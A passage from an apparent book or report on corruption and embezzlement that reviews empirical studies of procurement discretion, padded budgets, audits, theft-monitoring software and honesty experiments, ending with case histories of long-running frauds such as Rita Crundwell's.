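To separate the two, they used the fact that public bodies could buy from a national procurement agency instead of their usual suppliers. Suppose the agency sells a desk chair for €100, and two officials have each been paying €130. The first pays too much because his office's paperwork is so slow that suppliers charge extra. If he switches to the agency, his office saves €30 and he loses nothing. The second official's supplier secretly pays him €10 for every chair. Switching would also save his office €30 per chair, but he would lose his €10, so he has a reason to keep his supplier.

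In a working paper with the same title, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti call this a revealed preference argument, meaning that they infer what officials want from the officials' choices. If the bodies that had been paying the most are the most likely to switch, their high prices were probably passive waste. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that 83 per cent of the waste was passive and 17 per cent active. If the same split applied to the $50,000 that the factory overpaid for its parts, $41,500 would be passive waste and $8,500 active.

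These are shares of waste, not of spending. Public bodies that bought through the agency saved 28 per cent on average. If all of that saving had previously been waste, and 17 per cent of the waste was active, then active waste was just under 5 per cent of their previous spending. This estimate is probably too high, because a national agency can get lower prices by buying in bulk, and the officials who switched were the least likely to have been taking bribes.

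The 83 per cent includes honest mistakes, and red tape that the buyer may have had no power to remove. It probably also includes low effort. An official who never collects competing quotes saves himself work, but buying from the agency is easy too, so he would switch to it and look like a passive waster. Active waste is closer to diversion, although it could include favours that no rule forbids.

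The test can misclassify people in both directions. A corrupt official may switch to the agency because his own price for chairs looks suspicious once the agency has set one, and his waste would then count as passive. An honest official in a chaotic office may never get round to using the agency, and his waste would count as active.

Kickbacks are also harder to hide in purchases of standardised goods, because anyone can look up their prices. The active share could well be higher in construction or consultancy, where every job is different. But the estimate is still a useful corrective to the ACFE's finding that 83 per cent of its cases from purchasing departments involved corruption, because those cases were all frauds.

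If their split is right, ending every bribe and favour would remove only about a sixth of the waste. Total waste could even rise if the government did this by adding forms and approvals that made honest purchases more expensive. Whether officials should have more or less discretion therefore depends on how they use it.

### Contracts just under the limit

Many governments require an open auction for large contracts and let officials use a simpler procedure for small ones. Officials' discretion therefore changes sharply at a particular contract value, and researchers can use this change to study the effects of discretion.

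Hungary introduced such a limit in 2011. If an agency expected a purchase to cost less than 25 million forints (about $90,000), it could invite at least three firms of its own choice instead of holding an open auction. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied about 51,000 Hungarian contracts for goods and services from 2009 to 2014. Before the reform, agencies used high-discretion procedures for about 3.5 per cent of contracts and 6 per cent of spending. Afterwards they used them for more than half of contracts and more than a third of spending.

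Agencies set a contract's expected value themselves, before choosing the procedure. After the reform, the number of contracts spiked just below 25 million forints and fell just above it. Economists call this bunching and measure it by comparing the number of contracts just under a limit with an estimate of how many there would be without the limit. The estimate comes from earlier years or from a smooth curve through the rest of the data. If 60 contracts a year used to fall in the last million forints below the limit and 200 do now, the excess is 140.

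The Hungarian news site Atlatszo found bids of 24.9 million, 24.99 million and 24,999,999 forints, all just below the limit of 25 million. According to Atlatszo, suppliers earned almost 6 billion forints in total from contracts just below the limit, equivalent to about 240 contracts of the maximum size.

Officials can get under a limit either by reducing a contract's value or by splitting it into several contracts, and *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found both in Colombia. The purchasing manager could split an $18,000 order by asking the supplier to bill it as two invoices of $9,000, each within her signature limit. In Hungary, splitting does not seem to have been the main method, because the spike remained when Szucs added up each agency's contracts with the same supplier in a year. He concludes that agencies were willing to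 buy less than they wanted in exchange for more say over the supplier.

### The cost of discretion in Hungary

Comparing contracts just below the limit with those just above it is a simple way to measure the effect of discretion, but bunching makes the comparison unreliable. The agencies that keep their contracts under the limit may differ from the rest. A corrupt official has more reason to want discretion and might have picked a poor supplier even in an open auction, while an incompetent official may find auctions too much work.

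Szucs corrects for this by looking at what happened to the auctions that remained. After the reform, officials who wanted discretion stopped holding auctions for small contracts, but had to keep holding them for large ones. If the winners of small auctions became more productive after these officials left, then the officials who left must have tended to choose less productive firms. He estimated the effect of discretion with two models, one of which makes stronger assumptions about what officials want:

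| Effect of discretion | Comparison at the limit | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, relative to expected value | 9% higher | 8% higher | 6% higher |
| Productivity of the winning firm | 32% lower | 12% lower | 10% lower |

The correction hardly changes the price but removes about two thirds of the productivity gap. Most of that gap therefore arose because the agencies that chose discretion would have hired less productive firms anyway.

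Szucs estimates that the reform moved about 2 per cent of total contract value from taxpayers to firms. This is consistent with his other figures, since a price increase of 6 per cent on about a third of spending is 2 per cent overall. It also shows that actual losses can be much smaller than the amount exposed. Officials gained more discretion over more than a third of spending, but the loss averaged about 2 per cent of the total.

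The price measure is the winning bid divided by the expected value, which the agency chooses, so an agency can raise the measured price by lowering its estimate. Suppose an official thinks a job is worth 27 million forints and the winner bids 24.5 million, or 91 per cent of the expected value. If the official had written down 24.9 million to get under the limit, the same bid would have been 98 per cent, and the measured price would have been 8 per cent higher although the government paid the same amount. Adding up each supplier's contracts would reveal splitting, but not estimates that officials had deliberately set too low. The problem should be worst near the limit, so it affects the simple comparison more than the models, which also use contracts further from the limit.

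The money that went to firms was not necessarily diverted. Some of it may have reached officials as kickbacks, some may have been a favour to friends of the governing party, and some may have been lost through poor purchasing decisions. Szucs assumes in his model that firms pay officials a share of the price and that politically connected firms pay a larger share, but he did not observe kickbacks.

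His evidence of favouritism is more direct. He used a list of the 500 firms that earned the most from public contracts. Research assistants had compared the names of the firms' owners, directors and managers with those of political candidates and searched the news for other ties to parties. Where at least one politically connected firm took part, a connected firm won 58 per cent of the high-discretion contracts and 38 per cent of the others. In his model, agencies would also give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to gain discretion when a connected firm was bidding than when none was.

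But the assistants identified a politically connected bidder in only about 4 per cent of all tenders. They didn't check smaller firms, which may also have had political ties, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, most of the price increase came from contracts with no evidence for or against such ties.

The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), again finds higher prices, less productive contractors and gains for firms with ties to the governing party. The title now refers to favouritism instead of corruption, which is closer to what the data can show.

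In the 2017 model, a limit can also raise average productivity, because agencies that choose unproductive firms shrink their contracts to stay under it, so less money goes to those firms. This benefit outweighs the harm from discretion when the limit is below 15 million forints. Szucs puts the best limit at about 6 million forints, less than a quarter of the actual one.

### Anonymous owners in the Czech Republic

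Palguta and Pertold, whom Szucs cites, found that officials in the Czech Republic also set contract values to avoid auctions. A 2006 reform let officials invite as few as five firms of their choice to bid on construction contracts worth less than 20 million crowns (about $1 million). Contracts bunched under this limit and under the equivalent limits for goods and services. Palguta and Pertold estimated that officials had manipulated about 11 per cent of the contracts awarded through the new procedure.

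The spike stayed at the limit of 20 million crowns even as inflation raised building costs. If it had appeared only because the government needed a lot of buildings worth slightly less than that, it should have moved up with those costs.

Czech law at the time let a company issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so nobody could find out who owned the company. An official could secretly own such a company and award it contracts. After the reform, the chance that a construction contract just under the limit would go to an anonymously owned firm roughly tripled.

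This tripling was an increase of only about 3 percentage points, so well over 90 per cent of the contracts just under the limit still went to firms with traceable owners. When anonymous firms won these construction contracts, their prices were about 9 percentage points higher relative to the expected value. This might reflect kickbacks, but Palguta and Pertold could not observe the quality of the work, and some of these contracts may have involved more work.

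### Better results in Italy

Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, compared Italian public works on either side of a limit below which buyers could more easily restrict an auction to invited firms. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but it did not worsen any of the outcomes they observed and may have improved some. The result held after they accounted for local corruption and court efficiency.

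A firm may win contracts repeatedly because it belongs to the official's relative or because it is the only builder in the province that finishes on time. Telling these cases apart requires data on how the work turned out. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) uses such data for Italian works from 2000 to 2005, when there were limits at €200,000 and €300,000. Above the higher limit, officials could restrict bidding only after a disaster or in similarly extreme conditions, and had to justify doing so to a regulator. Below that limit, they needed only a technical reason, an emergency or an earlier auction that had failed.

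Italian officials manipulated contract values to get below both limits, as officials did in Hungary, although Italian law expressly forbids it. Manipulation reduced the number of bidders and had mixed effects on winners' discounts. But the works took less time, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns, and the winning firms were less likely to be in financial trouble. After a 2006 reform moved the limits, officials manipulated less and used less discretion, and the results got worse.

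The manipulation came mainly from bodies whose heads the government appoints, such as ministries and the road authority, and hardly at all from bodies with elected heads, such as municipalities and provinces. Coviello and colleagues suggest that elected officials fear a scandal over a manipulated contract because it could break before the next election, while voters may not notice slow construction until much later. The appointed bodies also had better-qualified procurement staff who stayed longer, which may partly explain their good results.

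This makes it hard to count every broken rule as diversion. An official who understates the value of a bridge so that he can hire a reliable builder has broken the law, but he has used the money for an authorised purpose, building the bridge the government wanted.

Good results do not prove that an official was honest. In a model by Coviello and colleagues, an official who cares about quality picks the best builder, and may do so with or without taking a bribe. Prices and quality are higher in both cases, so the researchers cannot tell from their data whether officials took bribes. A kickback from a competent builder is still diversion, and it is harder to notice than one from an incompetent builder.

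### Why discretion helps in some places and hurts in others

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers could measure. The Czech and Hungarian studies relied on prices and who won the contracts, while much of the benefit in Italy appeared later, as fewer delays and overruns. If a Hungarian agency paid 6 per cent more for a supplier who delivered on time, it may have got a fair deal. The winners' lower productivity makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The purchases also differ, since Szucs excluded construction and the Italian studies cover only public works, where the choice of builder matters a great deal.

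Coviello and colleagues put more weight on institutions. They cite a cross-country comparison that found that Italy has some of the world's strictest procurement rules, and that the effects of rules and discretion depend on where they apply. A little discretion helps where the rules are already too tight. Italy also monitors its contracts more closely than most comparable countries. They add that Carril (2021) found similar results in the United States, where contracts that officials had deliberately kept under a federal limit performed better afterwards.

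The same discretion can have opposite effects on average simply because the mix of officials differs. Suppose, with invented figures, that discretion lets an honest and competent official save 5 per cent by avoiding bad suppliers, and lets a dishonest one overpay a friend by 15 per cent. If a share x of officials is dishonest, the average change in cost is:

15x − 5(1 − x) = 20x − 5 per cent

Giving officials discretion saves 3 per cent on average if 10 per cent of them are dishonest, breaks even if 25 per cent are, and costs 3 per cent if 40 per cent are. In each case a dishonest official can cause a 15 per cent loss, so good average results, like a clean record, do not show that exposure is low.

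This also explains how a procedure could work well in one country and badly in a neighbouring one. But several other explanations fit the evidence too, and four or five national studies are too few to choose between them. Experiments avoid part of the problem, because the officials in them do not choose whether they get discretion. Researchers have run one on purchasing autonomy in Pakistan.

### Padded budgets

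Procurement studies can compare prices, but most of a manager's spending has no market price as a benchmark. The manager usually knows better than head office how much she needs, and she may ask for more than that. If she could run her division on $1 million a year but persuades the company to give her $1.2 million, a sixth of her budget is slack.

Schiff and Lewin made an early estimate of padding of this kind in the budgets of company divisions. Such estimates are difficult because accounts don't record how much money a division really needs. Comparing the budget with actual spending doesn't help much, because a manager who expects head office to take back unspent money will spend it all. Seeing what happens after a cut is more informative. If head office cuts the budget by 10 per cent and the division produces as much as before, the budget was probably at least 10 per cent too large, unless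 the manager coped by putting off repairs. Researchers can also ask managers in confidence, but the managers may not know how much padding there is, or may boast about it. And companies that let outsiders watch their budget negotiations are unlikely to be typical.

Padding is slack, but not necessarily diversion. The manager may keep it as a reserve for a bad month, which the company might want her to have. She may spend it on an assistant she doesn't need. Or she may steal it, and then the padding helps hide the theft.

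If the purchasing manager has persuaded the company to budget $420,000 a month for parts that cost $400,000, she can approve $20,000 of false invoices every month and stay on budget. The finance director, who looks for overspending, will find none. Padding can therefore increase the amount she could steal by delaying discovery, even if her authority stays the same. An estimate of padding would not show how many managers use it to hide theft.

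### What buyers pay for control of a company

Controlling shareholders are partly principals themselves. Suppose a woman owns 40 per cent of a listed company and controls its board. Like Jensen and Meckling's manager, she bears only part of the cost of what she takes, 40 cents in the dollar. Benefits she gets from control and does not share with other investors are called private benefits of control.

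Controlling shareholders won't publish a list of the private benefits they get from control, but Dyck and Zingales (2004) infer these benefits from the premium that buyers pay for controlling blocks. A share in the block carries the same right to dividends as an ordinary share, so a buyer who pays more for it presumably expects to get something from control that ordinary shareholders will not.

For example, suppose the company has 10 million shares and the buyer pays $13 each for her 4 million. After the sale is announced, the other shares trade at $10. The comparison should use this price because it already includes any improvement that investors expect from the new owner. The buyer has paid an extra $3 on each of 4 million shares, or $12 million. At $10 a share, the company's equity is worth $100 million, so control is worth 12 per cent of it.

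The buyer pays the 12 per cent up front for everything he expects to gain while he keeps control, so it is not an annual rate. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $12 million is equivalent to $1.2 million a year, or 1.2 per cent of the equity.

The premium also covers more than diversion. The buyer may plan to sell the company goods from his other businesses at inflated prices, but he may also enjoy owning a newspaper, or expect legitimate savings in his other businesses that outside shareholders will not share. He may also have paid too much. If he bargained well, the premium is smaller than the benefits he expects, because he did not pay the seller for all of them. The premium is best read as a market estimate of all the private benefits of control, and diversion is an unknown part of it.

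The premium reflects what the buyer expects to take, given the courts, the newspapers and his own conscience, so it doesn't measure exposure either. A controlling owner in a country with strict courts may have the same authority over the company's bank account as one in a country with weak courts, yet his stake may sell at a much smaller premium.

### Loans to controlling owners

Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010) trace the money more directly, through loans from Chinese listed companies to their controlling owners. These loans appear in ordinary accounts. If an owner took $20 million and recorded nothing, an auditor ought to notice the missing cash, but a company that lends him the money still has a $20 million asset on paper, his promise to repay.

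How much the other shareholders lose depends on whether the borrower repays the loan, and on what terms. Suppose the company has assets of $200 million and the loan is $20 million, or 10 per cent of them. If he repays it after three years without interest, when a bank would have charged 6 per cent a year, the company loses about $3.2 million in present value, or 1.6 per cent of its assets. If he never repays, it loses the full 10 per cent. The size of the loan is therefore a good measure of how much of the company's money was at risk, and an upper limit on the loss from it.

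Some loans within a group of companies are sensible, such as when a parent company needs cash for a month and pays a fair rate for it. A loan becomes diversion when the owner arranges it for his own purposes, on terms that the other shareholders did not accept and would not have accepted. Low interest and missed repayments are better evidence of diversion than the existence of a loan.

These loans also differ from most of the ACFE's schemes because the owner may hardly need to hide them. An outside shareholder who reads the accounts can see that the money has gone but may still be unable to get it back, because the owner controls the board that would have to ask for it. The owner can then go on borrowing after the loans are discovered, in which case the formula for loss at discovery understates the damage.

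### Company aircraft

Executives also receive benefits in kind. Yermack (2006) studied one of these, chief executives' use of company aircraft. A flight can be a business expense or a private benefit, and the destination doesn't always show which, as when a factory is next to a golf course.

Whether a perk counts as pay or diversion depends on what the principal has agreed to, as with the government car that an employee drives home. A chief executive's holiday flights are part of his pay if the board has approved them and told shareholders, but they are diversion if he has recorded the holidays as business trips.

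The sums are small for a large company. If a chief executive takes $300,000 worth of private flights a year and the company is worth $5 billion, the flights cost 0.006 per cent of its value each year. The company could lose far more through his decisions, because he can approve acquisitions thousands of times larger than the cost of the flights.

Shareholders may still care about the chief executive's personal flights because of what they suggest about his other decisions. A board that lets him use the company plane for holidays may also let him overpay for a rival company. Researchers can look for this by checking whether a company's market value falls by more than the cost of such a perk when the company first discloses it. A large fall would not show that the flights had caused the harm, because investors might have inferred from the disclosure that the board is weak or that the chief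 executive has lost interest in the work.

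## Experiments on monitoring and honesty

In the ACFE's survey, organisations with surprise audits had smaller losses, but they may also have been better run. A researcher can remove that doubt by choosing at random whom to audit. The audited and unaudited groups then differ only by chance before the audits begin, so if the audited group later steals much less, the audits are the likely reason.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

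Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran such an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for the work, more than the average village's annual budget. An elected team bought sand, rocks and gravel and hired labourers. The team could steal by getting a supplier to list more rock on the receipt than he had delivered, or by billing the project for the wages of neighbours who had worked for free.

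Government auditors normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. In 283 of the villages, Olken's staff announced that an audit was certain. They did so after the programme had awarded the money but before anyone had bought materials, so the news could not affect the budget or the design of the road. Olken randomised whole subdistricts instead of single villages, because officials in neighbouring villages might otherwise have expected an audit too.

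To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had really cost and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in every finished road to measure the thickness of the layers, while surveyors asked about local prices and the wages paid to labourers. Some sand always blows off the lorry, so his team also built four short test roads, measured the materials before and after, and allowed for normal losses. The village had to account for every rupiah of its grant, so any stolen money had to be in the gap between claimed and estimated spending.

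| Spending on | Missing, no audit announced | Missing, audit announced | Estimated effect of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 points |
| Road, culverts and walls | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 points |
| Materials for the road | 24.0% | 16.2% | −7.8 points |
| Unskilled labour on the road | 31.2% | 23.1% | −7.7 points |

The estimates adjust for other treatments in the experiment, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the columns. The percentages are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate the missing share. A figure of 27.7 means that about $24 of every $100 claimed was missing. The estimated share also depends on the allowance for normal losses, but an error in that allowance would affect both groups alike.

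Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, a 30 per cent reduction. The estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the road, culverts and walls together runs from less than 1 point to more than 17. One of his alternative calculations for the road alone gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

Almost all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Reported prices matched market prices even where no audit was expected, presumably because the price of gravel is much easier to check than the amount in a finished road. A comparison of unit prices, like the one that revealed waste in Italian public bodies, would have found nothing wrong in these villages.

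A larger share also went missing where the budget per kilometre was higher. Hanson guessed that losses to agents grow roughly in proportion to activity, but here they grew faster than the budget. This is only weak evidence against his guess, because a higher budget per kilometre can mean more money for the same job instead of more work.

### What certain audits did not stop

Officials who knew that auditors were coming still left almost a fifth of the spending unexplained. The auditors found at least one fault in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly in the paperwork. For example, 38 per cent of villages had not followed the tendering procedure, and 17 per cent had too few receipts. Hardly any of this would have supported a prosecution. The probability in the Becker–Stigler condition is the chance of being caught and punished, which can stay low even when an audit is certain.

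Officials with more to lose seem to have responded more to the audits. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent where the village head faced re-election within two years. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so a head who wanted another term had reason to worry about them even if no court acted on them.

Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist had less money missing in Olken's separate measurements, so the auditors cannot all have been inventing their reports, even though Tirole's model of collusion suggests they might have taken bribes to keep quiet. But this was a single round of audits, and Olken warns that auditors who returned year after year might start colluding with the officials. He suggests rotating them.

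Some of the diversion may have moved to hiring. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but not the list of people who had worked on it. Overall, 30 per cent of households had someone in paid work on the project. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get such work in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely.

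An official who expects an audit might hire relatives because he trusts them, not as a favour. Olken reasoned that if so, villagers with many social connections should also have got more of the jobs, and he found no clear sign that they did. He regards the evidence for nepotism as suggestive. Nepotism probably offset only part of the fall in theft, because unskilled wages were about a fifth of road spending and the relatives presumably did some work.

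The extra audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by $468. Subtracting $31 for the time villagers spent in meetings leaves a gain of about $100. A broader calculation gives a gain of about $250, mainly because it includes the faster wear of thin roads. Olken estimates that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road, so the loss to a principal can be several times what the agent gets. The experiment tested only two audit probabilities, 4 per cent and 100 per cent, so it cannot show whether auditing every second village would have prevented nearly as much theft for half the cost.

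### Villagers as monitors

Tips expose far more of the frauds in the ACFE's data than auditors do, which suggests that a principal might do better by involving more people in monitoring. Olken tested this in the same villages. The road teams had to account for their spending at public meetings, but these usually drew only 30 to 50 people, mostly from the village elite. In two thirds of the villages, his staff had 300 or 500 invitations sent out before each meeting. In half of those villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation.

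The invitations alone raised attendance by about 40 per cent, yet total missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing spending on materials did not fall. A labourer who finds out that the project has billed for his unpaid work can demand the money, whereas a villager who counts rocks to check for missing materials does all the work and shares the benefit with some 2,500 other adults.

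The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out, by 5 to 9 percentage points. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the returned forms gave the project better ratings even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently chosen people who would rate the project kindly. A principal learns little from complaints if the agent's friends choose who can make them.

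### Theft-monitoring software in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to report suspected theft by waiters. In the most common trick, a waiter takes payment for a drink, then uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. He has sold two drinks but recorded only one, and he keeps the money for the other.

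Installation dates depended on the schedule of the vendor's installation team, not on how much waiters were stealing. Although the software was not assigned at random, the researchers could therefore compare restaurants that already had it with others that were still waiting. The vendor also ran the software on old sales records, which let Pierce and colleagues measure theft from before the software was installed. Managers never saw those results.

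The software flagged an average of $108 of theft per restaurant per week, and installing it reduced this by about $24, or 22 per cent. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 per cent. The vendor had designed the software to report only thefts too blatant for the waiter to deny, so the flagged amount is certainly too low. If the whole increase in revenue came from sales that waiters had previously pocketed, they had been stealing about 7 per cent of revenue, compared with the 0.25 per cent that the software detected.

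Pierce and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. But the flagged theft that disappeared was worth only $24 a week to the staff of each restaurant. With tips at 14.8 per cent of the bill, the extra sales were worth about $440 a week to them, or 18 times as much. Waiters who had been content to forgo $440 in tips would hardly change their habits to replace $24. Either a lot of hidden theft also stopped, or something else made them sell more.

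The published version of *Cleaning House* considers several other mechanisms, including a stronger sense of fairness and a general feeling of being watched. The restaurants began to receive weekly rankings of their waiters' productivity at the same time. The rankings are probably not the main cause, because they left out bartenders, whose sales also rose.

Managers rarely used the reports to get rid of thieves. New waiters are expensive to train, and some managers would have had to replace much of their staff. Of the 22,150 waiters and bartenders in the data, the software flagged 4,034, or 18 per cent, for at least one theft committed before their restaurant installed it. The true share was probably higher, because the software ignored less obvious thefts and many restaurants had few records from the earlier period.

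Nearly all the improvement came from the same people stealing less. This supports the earlier suggestion that better detection makes people less inclined to steal, as well as cutting schemes short. Waiters whom the software had flagged became more likely than their colleagues to leave, but not especially in the two weeks after a report, so they probably weren't fired. Pierce and colleagues think these waiters may have gone to restaurants where stealing was easier, in which case part of the chains' gain came at the expense of other restaurants.

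### Whether the effects last

The reduction in flagged theft grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, so it was not just a reaction to the software being new. But not every restaurant had three months of data, so the later figure may be larger because it comes from a different set of restaurants. Waiters also had only three months to learn what the software misses. They might have switched to stealing food, which sales records would not show, and Pierce and colleagues acknowledge they could not check this.

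Tracking prices over a longer period can help show whether the effect of monitoring lasts. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) followed the prices that hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for supplies through a crackdown on corruption. If buyers overpay less at first and then drift back as the auditors lose interest, a single measurement like Olken's would miss the change. But when a crackdown reaches every hospital at once, there is no untreated group for comparison, and a general fall in market prices could look like a fall in corruption. As the Javanese roads suggest, price data can also miss short deliveries, since a hospital that pays the right price for 1,000 syringes but receives 800 would look honest.

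### Who responds to monitoring

An average effect can hide large differences between people. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how closely call-centre employees were monitored to test the "rational cheater" model, in which employees cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the study covered 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. They could cheat by reporting donations that nobody had agreed to make.

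A significant fraction of the employees behaved as the model predicts. According to Pierce and colleagues, a higher risk of an audit led some workers, but not all, to make fewer false reports. Olken cites the same experiment as evidence that each further increase in monitoring achieves less than the one before.

This matters when an employer uses past losses to decide how much checking she needs. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 callers fabricate a tenth of their donations when checks are rare, and the other 60 never cheat. The employer finds that 4 per cent of donations are false and concludes that rare checks are good enough. If she then replaced the 60 honest callers with callers who cheat like the other 40, the rate would rise to 10 per cent with no change in the checks.

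Pay can also change how much people cheat. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes another call-centre experiment, with more than 80 workers and more than 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers according to their performance relative to one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. Tips seem to have worked better in the restaurants, perhaps because waiters cannot easily fake customer satisfaction.

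### More autonomy for purchasing officers in Pakistan

Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) gave some Pakistani procurement officers more autonomy and others performance pay. The added autonomy relaxed controls on officers, whereas the monitoring experiments tightened them. The results depended on the type of supervisor the officer had.

The reason is that a supervisor who approves purchases can raise their cost as well as lower it. He may catch an officer who overpays a friend, or he may sit on the paperwork until suppliers charge extra for the wait. Some invented prices for a box of printer paper that should cost $100 show how much this matters. Left alone, the officer pays $110. A diligent supervisor gets the price down to $100, while an obstructive one corrects nothing and adds $20 through delays:

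| Supervisor | Price with supervision | Price with autonomy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | $100 | $110 | +$10 |
| Obstructive | $130 | $110 | −$20 |

The officer is equally prone to overpay in both rows. Giving him autonomy exposes the principal to his faults but protects her from the supervisor's, so she gains only if the supervisor's are worse. Performance pay helps in the opposite case, when the officer's faults are worse. A bonus for low prices gives the officer good reason to look for a cheaper supplier, but he can do little about the $20 if the supervisor still controls approvals.

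This also partly explains why discretion helped in Italy and hurt in Hungary. The earlier example covered only how many officials were dishonest, but the quality of the people who would otherwise check them matters just as much. A principal therefore cannot assume that each additional approval reduces her exposure, since the approver can misuse his own authority.

### Honesty when nobody can check

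The road teams, waiters and callers all ran some risk of being caught. Laboratory experiments can remove that risk. A participant rolls a die where no one can see it, reports the number and receives that many dollars. The experimenter cannot tell whether a particular participant lied, but she knows what a large group of honest people would report on average.

If participants roll a die in private and earn $1 for each point they report, an honest group would average $3.50 and a group in which everyone reported a six would average $6, so lying can gain up to $2.50 per person on average. If the actual average were $4.25, participants would have taken $0.75 of that, or 30 per cent, and forgone the other 70 per cent. A coin flip lets researchers estimate how many people lie. If heads pays $10 and 60 of 100 people report it, about 10 of the 50 or so who got tails must have lied, which is about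 20 per cent of those who could gain by lying.

Those figures are only illustrations, but Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) found in a meta-analysis of such experiments that people forgo most of the available gain, even though no one could prove they had lied if they took it all. Some may dislike lying, and others may dislike looking like a liar, even to a stranger who can only suspect them.

An average of $4.25 could arise if 30 per cent of participants claim a six whatever they roll and the rest are honest. It could also arise if many participants exaggerate less, for example by reporting a one as a four, and hardly anyone falsely claims a six. The distribution of reports helps to distinguish these cases, because only sixes are too common in the first, while there are too many fours and fives as well in the second.

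The difference affects what one can infer from recorded thefts. If a few people take everything they can and the rest take nothing, each recorded loss is a good measure of what that thief could have taken, and only the total across all employees understates what the opportunity allows. If people take only part of what they could, each discovered loss is too low as well, as with the purchasing manager who took $60,000 when she could have taken $200,000.

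The experiments support treating the amount people steal as a poor guide to how much their positions would let them steal. An agent without the scruples that hold most people back could take much more under the same controls. It would be a mistake to estimate this larger amount by dividing the ACFE's median loss by 0.3, or by whatever share people take in the laboratory, because that share includes people who took nothing and the ACFE's cases do not.

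### Small stakes and real jobs

Laboratory experiments with stakes of a few dollars may reveal little about embezzlement. A person who would not lie for $2.50 might well lie for $250,000, though she might also be more afraid of the consequences. Many participants are students, who have no mortgage and no grudge against an employer. They also decide within a few minutes, while an employee can spend years persuading herself that the company owes her something.

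The field experiments answer some of this, since they studied people in ordinary jobs rather than students in a laboratory. The software flagged no theft in 87 per cent of the weeks that a restaurant waiter worked. It missed less obvious thefts, so this does not prove that most waiters were honest, but they evidently did not take every chance to steal. Some of the callers in Nagin and colleagues' experiment also did not behave as rational cheaters, but they too were handling small sums.

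The stakes on Java were much higher. In villages that expected no audit, roughly $2,100 of an average project went missing, at a time when a typical villager in the region spent about $15 a month. That would have covered one person's spending for more than 11 years, though several people probably shared it. An audit was unlikely and prosecution even less likely, yet officials left about three quarters of the money in the project. Conscience may explain this, but so may the need to build some kind of road, since neighbours would have noticed if there were none.

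People in die-roll experiments forgo most of what they could gain by lying, but the Ugandan grants show that it is risky to expect the same restraint from officials. Those grants were unguarded, and the average school received only 13 per cent of its grant.

The objection about stakes therefore still largely applies to large sums. Researchers can hardly give people unchecked control of millions of dollars to see what they do, though employers have sometimes done so by accident.

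## Case histories of long-running diversion

The ACFE caps the largest losses in its survey, so evidence on how much one trusted person can take has to come from individual cases. Prosecutors and official inquiries have documented several in detail.

### Two decades in a small town

In 1983, Rita Crundwell became comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, and controlled its bank accounts. According to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, she opened a secret account in the city's name in December 1990 and moved $53.7 million into it over the next two decades. She spent the money on her horse-breeding business, property and cars. She created 159 fake State of Illinois invoices to satisfy the city's auditors.

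She took about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, a compound growth rate of almost 23 per cent a year. Multiplying her first year's theft by 20 would have predicted a total of $3.6 million, about 7 per cent of the actual total.

Crundwell took about $3,400 per resident of Dixon. Prosecutors did not give the size of the city's budget, so the share she took is unknown. The city had to cut spending. Crundwell attended the budget meetings and blamed the shortage on the economy and on late payments from the state.

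She was caught because she took extended leave in 2011. She added 12 weeks of unpaid leave to her four weeks of paid holiday, and the employee who stood in for her requested all the city's bank statements. During other absences, she had asked a relative or colleagues to collect the city's post and set hers aside. A rule that everyone must take holidays would therefore not have been enough unless somebody else also did her job and looked at everything.

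Under the simple model in which half of the remaining schemes are discovered every 12 months, a scheme has about one chance in a million of lasting 20 years. With the 23-month median for owners and executives, the chance is about 1 in 1,400. Neither figure fits Crundwell's case very well, because her risk of discovery in an ordinary month was probably close to zero while she controlled both the accounts and the mail.

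### Army grants and university computers

Janet Mello, a civilian employee of the US Army in Texas, stole $108.9 million in grant money between December 2016 and August 2023. She was the financial manager who determined whether grant money was available for a programme serving military families, according to ABC News' *Former US Army civilian employee sentenced to 15 years*. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Army Civilian Employee Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* reports that she formed a business solely to receive the grants. She requested about $117 million in 49 applications.

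The average payment was $2.2 million, more than 20 times the ACFE's median loss for a whole scheme. Evidently nobody who could stop the payments had found out that the business did nothing for military children.

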